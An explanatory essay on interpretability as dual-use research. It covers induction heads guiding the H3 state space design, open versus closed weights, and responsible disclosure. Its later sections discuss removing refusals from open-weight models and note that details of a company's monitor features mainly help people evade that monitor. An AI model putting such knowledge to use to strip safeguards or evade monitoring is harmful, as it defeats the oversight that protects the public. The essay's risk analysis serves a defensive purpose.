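State space models are an alternative to transformers. Transformers use attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation required grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model updates a running memory of fixed size, so its computation grows almost in proportion to the length. But these models were worse at predicting text. To find out why, Fu and colleagues tested them on two artificial tasks. Earlier researchers had argued that the ability to solve such tasks explains most of in-context learning, which is a model's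 ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. In the induction task, a model has to recall which token came after a special marker. In the recall task, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and has to answer "2".

The existing models did badly, which suggested that they couldn't recall what followed a particular token or compare tokens across a sequence. The new layer, H3, can do both. One of its memories holds recent tokens, so when the layer reads "2" it can check whether the previous token was "a". If it was, a multiplication stores the "2" in a long-term memory. When "a" appears again, another multiplication retrieves the "2".

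The table gives accuracy on the two tasks for two-layer models, and perplexity on web text for models with about 125 million parameters. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

| Model | Induction task | Recall task | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |
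| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.6 |

H3 reduced the gap with the transformer from 3.4 points to 0.4, a real gain from an interpretability finding. With two attention layers, H3 beat the transformer by a full point. But Gated State Spaces, which had nearly failed the induction task, came within 0.2 points of H3 once it also had two attention layers.

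*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports that induction heads also directly influenced Mamba, a later state space model that selects what to keep in its memory. *Mamba* (2023) reports that its selective layer can solve the induction task perfectly. Researchers still use such tasks to test new designs, as in *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026). However, most current language models are still transformers.

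Potts gives other examples, a leading image classifier from 2013 and an improvement to transformers for images, and says one could make a very long list. But Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that most papers citing interpretability research don't credit it with any change to training, architecture or evaluation. Both can be true, because even a long list may be a small part of a large field. Shovelain and Mckernon include DeepMind's 2022 work on how large a model should be for a given amount of computing power, but it doesn't fit, because that research compared the losses of many models and didn't require looking inside them.

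By 2026, more researchers were openly trying to improve capabilities this way. Zhang and colleagues list over 200 papers and treat capability and efficiency as goals alongside alignment. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes early successes in using attention patterns and intermediate activations to guide reinforcement learning for reasoning models. Orgad and colleagues say the field should aim for better performance as well as safety. But according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's researchers consider their own methods for shaping training immature and think developers probably shouldn't use them on frontier models yet.

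None of these cases involves a large jump in the abilities of a leading model, but companies don't publish everything about how they train their models, so outsiders may not see some gains. In 2025, Potts could name several improvements to models but no comparable success in safety, which fits Soares's prediction that improvements to models would come first. Google's probes for Gemini and Anthropic's audits of Claude have since made the record more balanced. Soares's main prediction is about a much more successful field than today's, so neither the small gains so far nor the recent safety uses can settle it.

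### Open and closed weights

Harmless steering can weaken a model's refusals by accident, and people who have its weights can use knowledge of its internals to weaken them on purpose. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a closed model answers 5% of harmful requests and the company's output filter misses 2% of those answers. Then 1 harmful request in 1,000 succeeds. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the filter, and if they also remove its refusals, it will answer every request, limited only by what it is able to do.

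Everyone who downloads an open-weight model is in this position, so its developer has to plan for the most dangerous version anyone could make. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore considers it necessary to retrain a model to bring out its worst-case capabilities, and to test them, before release. It reports that current safeguards built into the weights typically fail against the range of changes people can make. Since retraining can already undo refusals, a newly published interpretability method may add fairly little to this risk, mainly by making the changes cheaper or more precise.

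A more promising defence is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* organises safeguards by stage of the model's lifecycle, beginning with the choice of training data. If a model never learned something, it has no hidden ability that an edit could restore, although someone could still teach it that knowledge later.

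The other main safeguard is the decision whether to release the model, because nobody can reverse a release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the tests that OpenAI ran before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risks. Other leading open models did about as well, which made the release easier to justify by its marginal risk (the risk it adds to what already exists).

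Bengio and colleagues caution that small increases of this kind can add up. If ten releases each raise the risk by 2%, the risk rises by 22% in total, though no single release looks important. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends that developers meet concrete, testable safety criteria and withhold any model they can't release safely. Fixed criteria would prevent this gradual rise if all developers followed them, but a developer who withholds a model while a rival releases a similar one may prevent little harm.

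Closed weights give the defender an advantage, because only the developer can apply a published method to the model. However, they also prevent independent researchers from using the tools to check the model.

This advantage lasts only while the weights stay secret. In the earlier example, suppose that 1% of harmful requests went to stolen copies without safeguards. About 1.1% of all harmful requests would then succeed, nine tenths of them on stolen copies. Even a perfect output filter would reduce the total only to 1%, so the developer would gain far more by preventing the theft.

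### What to publish

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe interpretability methods as inherently dual-use and call responsible disclosure "essential". Researchers should consider the possible harm before publishing a detailed analysis of a safety-critical behaviour, and sometimes they shouldn't publish it. Anyone who finds a weakness in a deployed model should work with its developer to fix it before publishing. Developers should combine several kinds of safeguard and test them against attackers who know exactly how the safeguards work.

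But Barez and colleagues don't think dual use justifies restricting interpretability research itself. Openness lets other people check results, repeat experiments and find failures that might otherwise stay hidden. Their position seems right for most of the tools in use today. For example, a method for testing whether a probe is valid helps many people and gives an attacker little. An exception is a list of the exact features that a company's monitor watches, which mainly helps people who want to evade the monitor.

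Responsible disclosure works best for closed models, because the developer can change a monitor before the details are published. With an open model, delaying publication protects only future versions, since copies already downloaded stay as they are.

It is also much better suited to misuse than to the problem that worries Soares. If a finding could make all future models more capable, there is no single developer to warn and nothing to patch. Shovelain and Mckernon suggest sharing such findings only with selected people, much as a few secure laboratories keep samples of smallpox. Someone would have to notice the danger in time, which would have been hard with induction heads. They first attracted interest as an explanation of how transformers learn from their prompts, and within a couple of years researchers were using them to guide the design of competing models.
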